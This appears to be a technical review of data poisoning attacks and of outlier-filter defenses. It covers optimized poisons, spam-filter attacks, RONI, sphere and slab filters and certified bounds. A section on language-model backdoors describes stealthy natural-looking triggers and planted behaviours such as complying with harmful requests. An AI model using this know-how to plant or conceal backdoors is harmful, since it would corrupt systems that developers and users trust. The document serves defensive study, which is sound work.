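# Outlier filters for poisoned training data: optimized poisons and natural-looking language model triggers

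## Poisoned training data and the two kinds of attack compared

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. In a common defense called data sanitization, the defender removes suspicious examples before training. Most sanitization methods look for outliers, examples that lie far from the others by some measure, on the assumption that an example harmful enough to change a model will also look unusual. Whether that assumption holds depends a good deal on the attacker's goal and on whether the filter measures what the attacker changed.

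### How outside data gets in

Machine learning systems often learn from data that strangers produce. A spam filter may retrain on whatever mail arrives, and malware detectors learn from samples collected by web repositories and honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract attacks). Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that an attacker who cannot access an existing database can still send it new entries. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) observed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that an attacker may only need to open a user account to submit data.

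Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted mislabeled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. The survey also distinguishes three situations in which a developer is exposed: training a model from scratch on collected data, fine-tuning a pre-trained model from an untrusted source (training it further on a smaller dataset), and handing all of the training to an outside company. A sanitization filter can inspect only the data that the defender holds, so it cannot clean a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor or protect against a dishonest contractor.

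### What an attacker can aim for

The terms for attackers' aims come largely from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks on learning systems along three axes in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, and most of the same group refined the scheme in *The security of machine learning* (2010). Their main examples were spam filters and intrusion detectors, which sort inputs into harmful and harmless.

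The influence axis separates "causative" attacks, which alter the training data and so include poisoning by definition, from "exploratory" attacks, which only exploit the weaknesses of a finished model.

Another axis concerns the damage. In a security classifier, a false positive is a harmless input that the classifier flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. An integrity attack produces false negatives, so that spam reaches the inbox. An availability attack makes the system useless to its owner, usually through false positives, for example by sending legitimate mail to the spam folder until the owner switches the filter off. (The 2006 version drew availability more broadly and counted errors of both sorts, so long as there were enough of them to make the system unusable.)

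The remaining axis, specificity, matters most for outlier filters. A targeted attack concerns a particular input or a small set of inputs. For example, a merchant might want a rival's customers never to see one message. An indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of inputs. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) demonstrated both on a real filter, SpamBayes, with control of as little as 1% of the training messages. The Berkeley group called specificity a spectrum, and many attacks fall in the middle.

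Later usage is a little narrower. "Indiscriminate" now usually means poisoning that raises a model's error on inputs in general, and "targeted" means poisoning that changes its behavior only on particular inputs. Cinà and colleagues list backdoors as a separate category. A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. Backdoors are hard to place on the specificity axis because they affect only a narrow set of inputs, but the attacker can move almost any input into that set by adding the trigger. They are easier to place on the damage axis. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2018) class backdoors as integrity attacks and poisoning that maximizes error as an availability attack.

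### Poison computed to raise error

The 2012 work by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines is a clear example of an attack with an optimized poison, a training example whose features someone has computed to do the most damage to a particular kind of model. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them while tolerating some errors. Only the training examples on the edge of that margin, inside it or on the wrong side of it determine where the boundary falls.

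A single example can therefore matter a great deal. In one set of experiments, each classifier learned to tell two digits apart (7 from 1, 9 from 8 or 4 from 0) using 100 training examples from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attacker then added one more digit, choosing its label and computing its pixels to raise the classifier's error on a separate set of digits. In the runs shown, classification error rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. One poisoned digit added to 100 clean ones is a poisoning rate of 1%, relative to the clean data.

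Those runs are illustrations that used tiny training sets. Across many random draws, average error grew steadily as more poison was added, but the results varied widely from draw to draw. Comparing the poison with simple mislabeling is more informative. Each computation started from an ordinary digit with the wrong label, and the finished poison did far more harm than that mislabeled digit, so the damage came from the computed features as well as the label.

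The attacker in this experiment also had unusual advantages. The authors assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, which they call generally unrealistic but useful as a worst case. They also let the attacker choose the label. In a spam filter, users label the messages, so an attacker who can send any message still cannot guarantee that the recipient will mark it as legitimate.

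For a support vector machine with a straight boundary, the damage that the attack tried to maximize could grow without limit as the poisoned point moved away from the rest of the data. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the search ran to the corner of the permitted region and stopped only because it was not allowed to go further. An outlier filter ought to catch this sort of poison. The poisoned digits looked less unusual. The lower stroke of a 7, for example, straightened until the figure resembled a 1. The experiments did not test whether any filter would have caught these digits.

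### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoor attack leaves a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. The attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger and carry the attacker's chosen label, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. In an early demonstration on images, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a traffic-sign classifier that mistook stop signs with a particular mark for speed limit signs.

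Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, also poisoned the training data of a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text in sequence, and its training set held 10,000 reviews. With poisoned reviews equal to 1% of that number, the model classified about 95% of negative reviews containing the trigger as positive. This share of triggered inputs is called the attack success rate. On ordinary reviews, the poisoned model's accuracy stayed within 2% of a clean model's.

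The two attacks pose very different problems for a defender, though both used a poisoning rate of about 1%. In the digit experiment, Biggio and colleagues' poison multiplied the error on normal inputs, so a defender with some trustworthy test data would notice a problem, even without knowing which example caused it. The same test would reveal almost nothing about Dai and Chen's poison. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) likewise write that poisoning that impairs general performance is easier to detect on a validation set (examples held back for checking the model), while a backdoored model behaves normally there.

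Backdoor attacks on text use several kinds of trigger. A rare-token trigger is a meaningless string such as "cf". Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used such strings in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* to plant backdoors that survive later fine-tuning. An inserted-sentence trigger is a fixed sentence added to the text, such as the remark Dai and Chen used about having watched a 3D movie last weekend. A syntactic trigger is a sentence structure. Qi and colleagues used a subordinate clause followed by a main clause, as in "When it rains, the match stops". A style trigger is a manner of writing, such as that of the Bible or of poetry. Qi and five co-authors (2021) proposed this kind in *Mind the Style of Text!*, where a text is rewritten in the chosen style without changing its meaning.

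Researchers still test defenses against these types. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses rare tokens, an added phrase and a sentence structure as triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, includes a trigger that is just the phrasing of a request in Gen-Z slang. The planted behavior has changed more than the triggers have. Early text backdoors flipped a classifier's label. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks that make text-generating models comply with harmful requests, slant the sentiment of their answers or write exploitable code.

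Natural-looking triggers are made of fluent, ordinary language, such as a common phrase, a structure or a style. They are harder to spot than "cf", which a human reader might notice and which raises a text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds it. Examples with natural-looking triggers are still likely to be unusual in some respect, because a pattern that appeared constantly in clean examples with other labels would make a poor trigger. Biggio and Roli accordingly describe backdoor attacks as placing mislabeled points far from the rest of the training data. The defender's difficulty is measuring what is unusual about these examples without knowing what it is.

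### Score, threshold, discard

Sanitization filters differ mainly in how they measure unusualness, and Koh and colleagues describe the form they share. The defender first computes whatever the filter needs, such as the average of each class, from the clean and poisoned examples together. A score function s(x, y) then assigns each example, with features x and label y, a number for how anomalous it is. The defender discards every example that scores above a threshold τ, often set to remove a fixed share of the data (say, the most anomalous 5% of each class), and trains on the rest. A filter's feasible set is all the examples it would let through, including ones nobody has written yet.

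Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the attacker supplied the 20, and the filter scores each point by its distance from the mean. The mean is 6, so the scores are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 14. With a threshold of 10, the filter discards only the 20, and the mean of the remaining points is 2.5. The poisoned point distorted the scores by raising the mean used to calculate them, but in this case the filter still removed it.

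Lowering the threshold to 4.5 makes the filter also discard the 1, which is a clean data point. A sanitization filter's true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it discards, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it discards. In the five-point example, the lower threshold leaves the true positive rate at 100% and raises the false positive rate from zero to 25%.

The case for removing outliers assumes that an attacker will make the poison differ from clean data because, as Koh and colleagues explain, poison that resembles clean data should do little to change the model. This assumption is plausible for an attacker who wants to shift the decision boundary for the whole dataset. It is weaker for a backdoor, where the poison only has to teach the model one extra association and can otherwise look like clean data.

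Koh and colleagues credit the term "data sanitization" to Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues' *Casting out Demons* (2008), although the same group had used it in the title of a 2007 workshop paper, *Data Sanitization*. The group was working on network security. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything else, so if its training traffic contains an attack, it will treat that attack as normal. This can happen even if nobody planted the attack to mislead the detector, because real traffic already contains attacks.

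Their filter worked by vote. They cut 300 hours of traffic into slices, typically three hours long, and trained a small detector, a "micro-model", on each. Every micro-model then labeled each packet in a further 100 hours of traffic as normal or abnormal. A packet's score was the share of micro-models that labeled it abnormal, in some versions weighted by how much data each had been trained on. Packets scoring at or below a threshold went into the final detector's training set. The reasoning was that any one attack is brief and would contaminate only a few slices, leaving most micro-models able to recognize it.

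On traffic from three servers, a detector called Anagram caught none of the attack packets without sanitization and all of them with it, with false alarms on at most 0.34% of normal traffic. A second detector, Payl, improved less, from 0%, 40% and 64% of attacks on the three servers to 77%, 61% and 87%, and its false alarms increased on two of them. The authors chose thresholds that maximized detection, which somewhat inflates the results. These percentages measure how the final detectors performed on later traffic, not what share of the bad training packets the filter removed. The filter certainly removed some good packets too, because according to the 2007 paper, rare but legitimate events disappear along with the attacks.

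The method also depends on attacks being rare and short-lived. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final model, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They proposed that different sites share their models of abnormal traffic, so that an attacker would have to contaminate all of them at once.

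## Reject on negative impact: testing what each message does to the filter

Cretu and colleagues judged a training example by whether models trained on other data labeled it abnormal. In the same year, Nelson and colleagues tried to directly measure the harm an example causes. Their defense for SpamBayes, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains the spam filter with and without a given message and compares how many other messages each version misclassifies. The defender doesn't need to know what an attack message looks like, but RONI can only detect harm that shows up in the messages used for the comparison.

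### How ordinary words spoil a spam filter

SpamBayes learns from messages already labeled as spam or legitimate. It gives each word w a score between 0 and 1:

score(w) = S(w) / (S(w) + L(w))

Here S(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and L(w) is the share of legitimate messages that do. SpamBayes also moves the scores of rarely seen words toward a preset value, but the examples below omit this adjustment. To classify a new message, SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, into one number between 0 and 1. By default, the message counts as legitimate if this number is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

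In what Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. The recipient correctly marks it as spam, and at the next retraining those words become signs of spam. Careful labeling gives no protection because the labels are already correct. A word that appears in 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages and none of 5,000 spam messages has a score of 0. After 101 attack messages containing the word, it appears in about 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, and its score is 0.91.

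Those 101 messages would make up 1% of the training set. At that poisoning rate, an attack using 90,000 common words from Usenet newsgroups made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% is a little misleading because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

Nelson's dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), considers an outlier filter that discards very long messages and finds it inadequate. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the test collection had more than 5,000 words, but the collection's creators had removed many attachments, so real mail may well be longer. An attacker could also spread the words over more messages.

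### Training with and without the message

To test a candidate message, the defender draws 20 messages at random from the existing training pool as a small training set and 50 more as a validation set. In the experiments, half of the messages were spam. The defender trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate, runs both on the validation set, and counts how many extra errors the candidate causes. The defender repeats this for five random draws and rejects the candidate if it causes many extra errors on average.

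A training set of 20 messages would make a poor spam filter, but it makes the effect of a single message easy to see. In the 10,000-message inbox above, one attack message would raise the word's score from 0 to only 0.09. In a set of ten spam and ten legitimate messages, one attack message would raise the score of a word that appears in one legitimate message and no spam from 0 to 0.48.

Nelson and colleagues tested the defense on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 repetitions of each of seven variants of the dictionary attack. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8, averaged over the five draws. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold of 5.5, for example, would reject all of the attack messages and keep all of the ordinary spam.

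The experiment was small, and the researchers called it preliminary. About 25 of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, so training on even harmless spam could make the filter misclassify nearly a fifth of them. The gap between harmless spam and attacks was only 2.4 messages. The threshold was also easy to place because the researchers already knew which messages were attacks. Every candidate was spam, so the test could not show how often RONI would reject legitimate mail.

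The same paper describes a defense that removes nothing from the training data. It trains the filter on half of the messages and uses the other half to choose new cut-offs for "legitimate" and "spam". This assumes that a dictionary attack raises all scores but preserves their order. Under attack, the filter never labeled legitimate mail as spam, but it labeled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages were only 1% of the inbox, so users would still have had to sort through it.

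### A larger test with a calibrated threshold

Four of the same researchers ran a more demanding test of RONI two years later. A defender who doesn't know which messages are attacks cannot look for a gap between attacks and ordinary mail, so Barreno and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary mail. They measured the effect of 25 legitimate and 25 spam messages on the filter and placed the threshold three standard deviations below the median effect. They set separate thresholds for accuracy on spam and accuracy on legitimate mail, and rejected any candidate that fell below either one. They now tested each candidate on three draws of 100 training messages and 100 validation messages.

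RONI again rejected every dictionary attack message, and the harm each one did was more than five standard deviations from the median. In inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with 1% attack messages, the Usenet version of the attack cut the share of legitimate mail classified correctly to 47% without RONI. With RONI, the share was 95%, close to the 97% that SpamBayes achieved with no attack and no defense.

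This time RONI also wrongly rejected 2.8% of ordinary legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Because attack messages are rare, even these low rates can mean that most of the discarded messages are ordinary ones. In an inbox with 1,000 ordinary messages and ten attack messages, RONI would discard about 30 ordinary messages to get rid of the ten attack messages. With no attack under way, the wrongful rejections lowered accuracy on legitimate mail by only two percentage points and raised accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. The authors suggest that some ordinary messages do the filter more harm than good.

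They were more worried about training time. Their unoptimized version increased it by two orders of magnitude because it trained several filters for every message. They also warned that RONI could slow down learning. When a user correctly labels a new kind of spam, the message may resemble legitimate mail more than it resembles old spam, so RONI may reject it. They left open whether the defense is worth these drawbacks in practice.

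Choosing a threshold remained a problem when other researchers used RONI. *Dancing in the Dark* (2018) applied it to a system where many participants train one model together and some send poisoned contributions. With half of the participants poisoning the model, the researchers varied the threshold from 0.5% to 5%. Lower thresholds removed the attackers sooner and let the model recover, but a threshold that was too low made false positives a bigger problem, especially when the system also used differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individuals' data.

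*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) notes that RONI has no rule for choosing the subsets on which to test an example, though that choice can affect both how much poison a method finds and how many of the examples it flags are actually poisoned. Koh and colleagues class RONI among the defenses that depend on a trusted set of clean data, which may be expensive or impossible to collect. A defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that and ignore the rest. If poison gets into the trusted set, the comparison becomes unreliable.

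### When the harm falls on a future message

The attacks that RONI caught all disrupted legitimate mail in general. A focused attack instead aims to block one message the victim has not yet received, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in that message, such as the names of the company and its products. In Nelson's dissertation, 101 such spam messages in an inbox of 10,000 caused SpamBayes to fail to recognize the target as legitimate in more than 90% of cases, even when the attacker knew only half of the target's words.

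In the 2008 experiment, RONI could not tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam. The validation messages come from mail that the victim already has. If hardly any of them mention the rival company, the filter can learn that the company's name is a sign of spam without making more errors on the validation set. (Backdoors exploit the same blind spot, since their harm appears only on inputs that contain the trigger.)

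To measure how much protection RONI gave, Barreno and colleagues varied how many of the target's words the attacker guessed correctly and recorded how often SpamBayes still labeled the target legitimate. Attack messages again made up 1% of the inbox.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target labeled legitimate, without RONI | Target labeled legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
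| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. The authors think this is probably because an attack message with more of the target's words also resembles other legitimate mail more, so some of its harm shows up in the validation set. Even then, the filter failed to classify about four in five targets as legitimate.

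### Testing against a known target

If the harm falls on a single input, the natural fix is to measure the harm on that input. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) introduces a version of RONI that does this, called target-aware RONI, or tRONI. The defender draws small random subsets of the training data and keeps only those that produce a classifier that gets the target right. The defender then adds the candidate example to each subset, retrains, and rejects the candidate if too large a share of the new classifiers get the target wrong. The procedure runs several times with progressively lower thresholds, so it removes the most harmful examples first and then looks for subtler ones.

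This requires the defender to know the target, a limitation that *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) also notes. In practice, defenders can use tRONI to investigate an error that somebody has already noticed, but it could not have protected the contract bid.

Suciu and colleagues tested both versions against their own targeted attack, designed to evade such defenses. Its poisoned examples have correct labels, and each has little effect by itself. The tests covered an Android malware detector, a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, and another that predicts which organizations will suffer a data breach. For ordinary RONI, they assumed that the defender has no clean data to test on. They also lowered its threshold in stages, an idea from a 2008 master's thesis by Udam Saini, one of RONI's original developers.

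Ordinary RONI corrected none of the errors the attack caused in the malware detector or the exploit predictor, and it repeatedly ran out of time on the breach predictor. tRONI corrected 15% of the errors in the malware detector, 40% in the exploit predictor and 20% in the breach predictor. With tRONI, however, the exploit predictor's overall performance fell to 67% of its level before any poisoning. The malware results cover only the 97 successful attacks on which RONI finished running.

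The researchers could not apply either version to their image classifier, a neural network, because each would have required training more than 50,000 networks for every threshold. Retraining SpamBayes hundreds of times is slow but feasible, since it can learn from a message by updating its word counts.

Suciu and colleagues also tried the voting method of Cretu and colleagues on the same attacks. It did better than tRONI on the breach predictor, whose data form a time series, correcting 55% of the errors while keeping performance at 91% of the original. But on the malware detector, it rejected the entire training set.

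Knowing the target did not help tRONI more, because it still examines training examples one at a time. Poisoned examples can together change the target's classification even if each has little effect alone. Lowering the threshold made both versions catch more of the poison but also reject more clean examples, and an attacker could respond by making each poisoned example even weaker.

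## Removing outliers and bounding the damage that remains

RONI evaluates training examples one at a time, and researchers could test it only against known attacks. To address both problems, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated an upper limit on the loss that any set of poisoned examples could cause after passing two simple outlier filters, in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). Such a limit, calculated under stated assumptions, is called a certified bound. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only indiscriminate ones, because it limits a model's average loss on ordinary inputs, and a backdoor barely changes that loss.

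The attacker in this framework knows the clean training data and the defender's method. The attacker can add εn poisoned examples to the n clean ones but cannot alter existing examples. The poisoning rate ε is relative to the clean data, so at a rate of 30% the poison makes up 23% of the total. The defender discards everything outside the filters' feasible set and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

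### The sphere and slab filters

Both filters start from the centroid of each class, which is the average position of its examples. Let c be the centroid of the class that an example x is labeled with, and c′ the centroid of the other class. The sphere filter keeps the example if it lies within a distance r of its own centroid:

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

The slab filter looks only at the direction that separates the classes. It keeps the example if

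|(x − c) · (c − c′)| ≤ s

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The result is how far the example lies from its centroid along the line between the two centroids, multiplied by the distance between the centroids. The examples that pass lie in a slab between two parallel planes.

Suppose the positive class has its centroid at (2, 0) and the negative class at (−2, 0), with r = 3 and s = 4. The table shows three examples, all labeled positive.

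| Position | Distance from centroid (limit 3) | Slab score (limit 4) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2.5) | 2.5 | 0 | Both filters keep it |
| (2, 5) | 5 | 0 | The sphere filter discards it |
| (−0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 10 | The slab filter discards it |

The example at (−0.5, 0) is closer to the negative centroid than to its own, so training on it would pull a classifier the wrong way. The sphere filter cannot distinguish it from the harmless example at (2, 2.5), which is as far from the centroid but in an unimportant direction. The slab filter can tell them apart, but on its own it would also keep a positive example at (2, 1000). Steinhardt and colleagues therefore kept only examples that passed both filters.

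Their illustrations set each threshold at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter discards 30% of the clean examples.

### How the bound works

The classifier in these experiments is a support vector machine trained with the hinge loss. For weights θ and a label y of +1 or −1, the loss on an example x is

max(0, 1 − y(θ · x))

The loss is zero if the classifier gets the example right by a comfortable margin. It reaches 1 at the decision boundary and keeps growing on the wrong side. Since every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, an average loss of 0.07 means the classifier gets at most 7% of examples wrong.

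The defender wants to limit the trained model's loss on new data. With enough training data and a model that does not overfit, this test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training examples. Losses are never negative, so adding in the losses on the poisoned examples can only increase the total:

test loss ≈ clean training loss ≤ loss on clean and poisoned data together

(All the totals are divided by n, the number of clean examples.)

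The defender doesn't know the poisoned examples, so the combined loss may seem no easier to limit. But training picks the model with the lowest combined loss. The defender can therefore take any other model as a reference, and the trained model's combined loss will be no higher than the reference model's. The reference model's loss on the poison is easy to limit, because there are only εn poisoned examples and each must lie in the feasible set. This gives the bound:

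test loss ≲ average clean loss + ε × worst loss at any point in the feasible set

Both losses on the right are the reference model's. Every reference model gives a valid bound, so the defender searches for the one that gives the lowest bound.

In a hypothetical case, an attacker adds 30 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, so ε = 0.03. A reference model has an average clean loss of 0.05, and its worst loss anywhere in the feasible set is 4. The bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.17, so at most 17% of new examples will be misclassified. A second reference model fits the clean data less well, with a loss of 0.08, but its worst loss is only 2, so it gives a better bound of 0.08 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.14. If the attacker added 300 poisoned examples instead, the second model's bound would be 0.68, which is nearly useless for a task with two classes.

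The filter is meant to keep the worst-case loss small by limiting where poisoned points can lie. Without that limit, there would usually be no useful bound on that loss.

The search for a good reference model also produces a candidate attack. The damage from that attack is a lower limit on the worst case, so the defender can see how much the upper limit might overstate it. For a fixed filter and a convex loss, Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the gap between the two limits on combined training loss disappears as the dataset grows.

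### What has to be true for the bound to hold

The argument depends on training finding the model with the lowest combined loss. This is realistic when the loss is a convex function of the weights, because training then can't get stuck in a local minimum with a higher loss. A neural network's loss is not convex, so an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum, and the trained model could then do worse than the reference model.

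The training set must also be large enough, and the model constrained enough, for clean training loss to predict test loss. Steinhardt and colleagues show that limiting the size of the weights keeps the two losses close, with a gap that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

The calculation also assumes that the defender trains on all the clean data, although the real filter discards some of it. This makes little difference if the discarded examples have little effect on the model, but if the filter removes a rare but important kind of example, the true loss could be higher than the bound. This is worth checking when the threshold discards as much as 30% of the clean data.

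Finally, calculating the average clean loss requires clean data, which a defender whose training set may already contain poison doesn't have. The paper therefore recommends using the bound at the design stage, when a developer can try a filter on datasets known to be clean. The bound is not a guarantee for a system in use, and the paper describes its bounds as approximate even where the assumptions are reasonable.

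### Image data resisted, film reviews did not

The first experiments tested an "oracle" defense. Its filters used the true class centroids, which the poison could not affect. This gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, so an attack that gets past the oracle defense would likely get past a realistic one too.

They tested it on 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST and on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 numbers from a neural network already trained to recognize images. With up to 30% poison, none of the attacks raised test error above 4% on either dataset. The certified limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish. Their own attack did the most damage. The others included a search of the kind that Biggio and colleagues used in 2012 and mislabeled copies of clean examples.

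The size of the bound shows why the attacks failed. It stayed below 0.1 at ε = 0.3, so the reference model's worst loss in the feasible set was at most about a third. A point with a hinge loss below 1 is on the correct side of the boundary, so the reference model correctly classified every point that could get through the filters. The attacker therefore could not add an example that really contradicted the clean data.

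The results on text were very different. On IMDB, a collection of 25,000 film reviews labeled as positive or negative, 3% poison raised test error from 12% to 23%, even though the filters again used the true centroids.

The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, each used as a feature, and most don't indicate whether the reviewer liked the film. According to Steinhardt and colleagues, such irrelevant features enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes further apart. For example, if two classes have centroids 1 apart, and examples typically differ from their centroid by 0.1 on each of 10,000 irrelevant features, then an ordinary example is about 10 away from its centroid, because √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10. A sphere wide enough to keep ordinary examples also lets a poisoned one move ten times the distance between the classes. The slab filter restricts movement along the line between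 the centroids, but a classifier's weights need not point along that line.

The certified bounds for text were also much less precise. A real document contains each word a whole number of times, but the bound allowed fractional counts to make the calculation manageable. This left a large gap between the damage the attacks did and the damage the bound allowed. A high bound for text may therefore partly reflect the approximation. The rise to 23% was measured with an attack that used valid word counts, so the approximation did not inflate it.

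Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, looked at the differences between datasets more systematically. They ran the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers with 3% poison and no filter. They then compared the damage with two ratios, both measured along the direction that the clean classifier uses to separate the classes. One divides the gap between the classes by the spread within them. The other divides the same gap by the range over which the attacker can place poison. These are their results for support vector machines:

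| Dataset | Error before poisoning | Increase in error (percentage points) | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ attacker's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Low ratios generally went with more damage. The original error rate was a poor predictor of damage. The classifier for Adult made many mistakes but was hard to poison. When Suya and colleagues removed the Enron messages closest to the decision boundary, the original error fell to 0.2%, yet poisoning still added 33 percentage points. They note that these are correlations, though they also proved similar relationships for a simple theoretical case. They derived a bound of the same form as the 2017 one, in which the attacker's range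 determines the worst loss.

A filter can reduce that range but can do little to change the gap between the classes. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters raised the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11 and left the first unchanged at 1.18. Poisoning increased error from 3.2% to 28.8% with the filters and from 2.9% to 34.8% without them, so the filters prevented only about a fifth of the damage.

### When the poison moves the centroids

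A defender usually has to estimate the centroids from the same data that the filter will clean. Suppose the clean data are split evenly between two classes and the attacker puts all the poison into one of them. At ε = 0.3, poisoned examples make up 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of that class. If they all lie at one point, they move the centroid 37.5% of the way toward that point, compared with less than 6% at ε = 0.03.

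Moving a centroid is especially harmful to the slab filter because it also rotates the line along which the filter measures distance. Steinhardt and colleagues found that the attacker could then place poison well outside the region allowed by the true centroids, and the sphere filter did not stop enough of it. With 30% poison, test error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish, where random guessing would give an error of about 50% on either dataset. With the true centroids, the certified limits at the same poisoning rate were 7% and 10%.

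With little poison, the estimated centroids were good enough. At rates up to 5%, the worst combined training loss on the digits was 0.12, which would mean at most 12% error, and results on Dogfish were similar. These limits are less certain than the earlier ones. Each poisoned example now affects whether the filter keeps the others, so the calculation has to consider all of them jointly. Random sampling approximates part of this calculation, and the proof that the upper and lower limits converge no longer applies.

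The attacks on images look somewhat stronger than they would be in practice, because the calculations required the poison to satisfy the filters but not to be a valid image, with every pixel in the permitted range. Suya and colleagues list such invalid points among the weaknesses of earlier evaluations. The upper bounds still hold, because they cover valid images as well as invalid ones.

One remedy is to calculate the centroids from data that the attacker cannot reach. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes that the defender starts with a clean set for this purpose and updates the model as new examples arrive. For both a centroid-distance filter and a slab filter, it gives conditions under which no number of poisoned examples can push the model to the attacker's chosen weights. Under other conditions, the attacker can push the model as close to those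 weights as desired despite the slab filter. So even a filter built from clean data can fail if its threshold or direction is unsuitable. Defenders without a clean set face the stronger attacks that Koh and colleagues developed against filters fitted to poisoned data.

### Later certificates

Most later methods for certifying resistance to poisoning limit or calculate the influence that changed training examples could have, rather than removing outliers. They therefore don't need to define what looks unusual.

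*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) handles non-convex losses by following the training process itself. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. At each step, the method calculates a range for every parameter that is wide enough to include any value the permitted poisoning could produce, then carries these ranges into the next step. The final ranges contain every model the attacker could have caused, along with many that no attacker could. If all of these models make the same prediction for a test input, the permitted poisoning cannot change that prediction. This holds even if training never finds the lowest loss.

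The extra models in the ranges can make the result too pessimistic to be useful. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing the poisoning, the whole of training and the final test as a single optimization problem, whose exact solution is the worst possible attack. The method was feasible only for small linear models. On a dataset with 100 training examples, it found the provable worst case within an hour for up to five changed labels, but not for six or more. The result applied only to one starting point for the model and one ordering of the data. On the same small problems, the range-based methods could not certify any accuracy above 0%, which Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues attribute to the small size of the datasets.

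Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who changes training labels to alter the classification of one test example. They proved that finding exactly how many label changes a dataset can withstand is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem efficiently, so better software may not help much with exact answers. They instead calculate upper and lower limits on the number of changes.

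Some recent certificates do cover backdoors. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), Rose and Oprea train thousands of classifiers, each on a small random sample of the training data with random noise added. They also add noise to the test image and combine the classifiers' predictions. If 1% of the training examples are poisoned, about 60% of samples of 50 examples contain no poison, and the noise blurs small changes in the rest. When the classifiers agree strongly enough, a calculation shows that no attacker within the stated limits could have changed the result.

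In a test on MNIST 1s and 7s, the attacker could alter 2% of the training images and also add a trigger to the test image. More than 45% of test images were still classified correctly, with a certificate. An earlier method that added noise but did not sample the data could certify almost nothing when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

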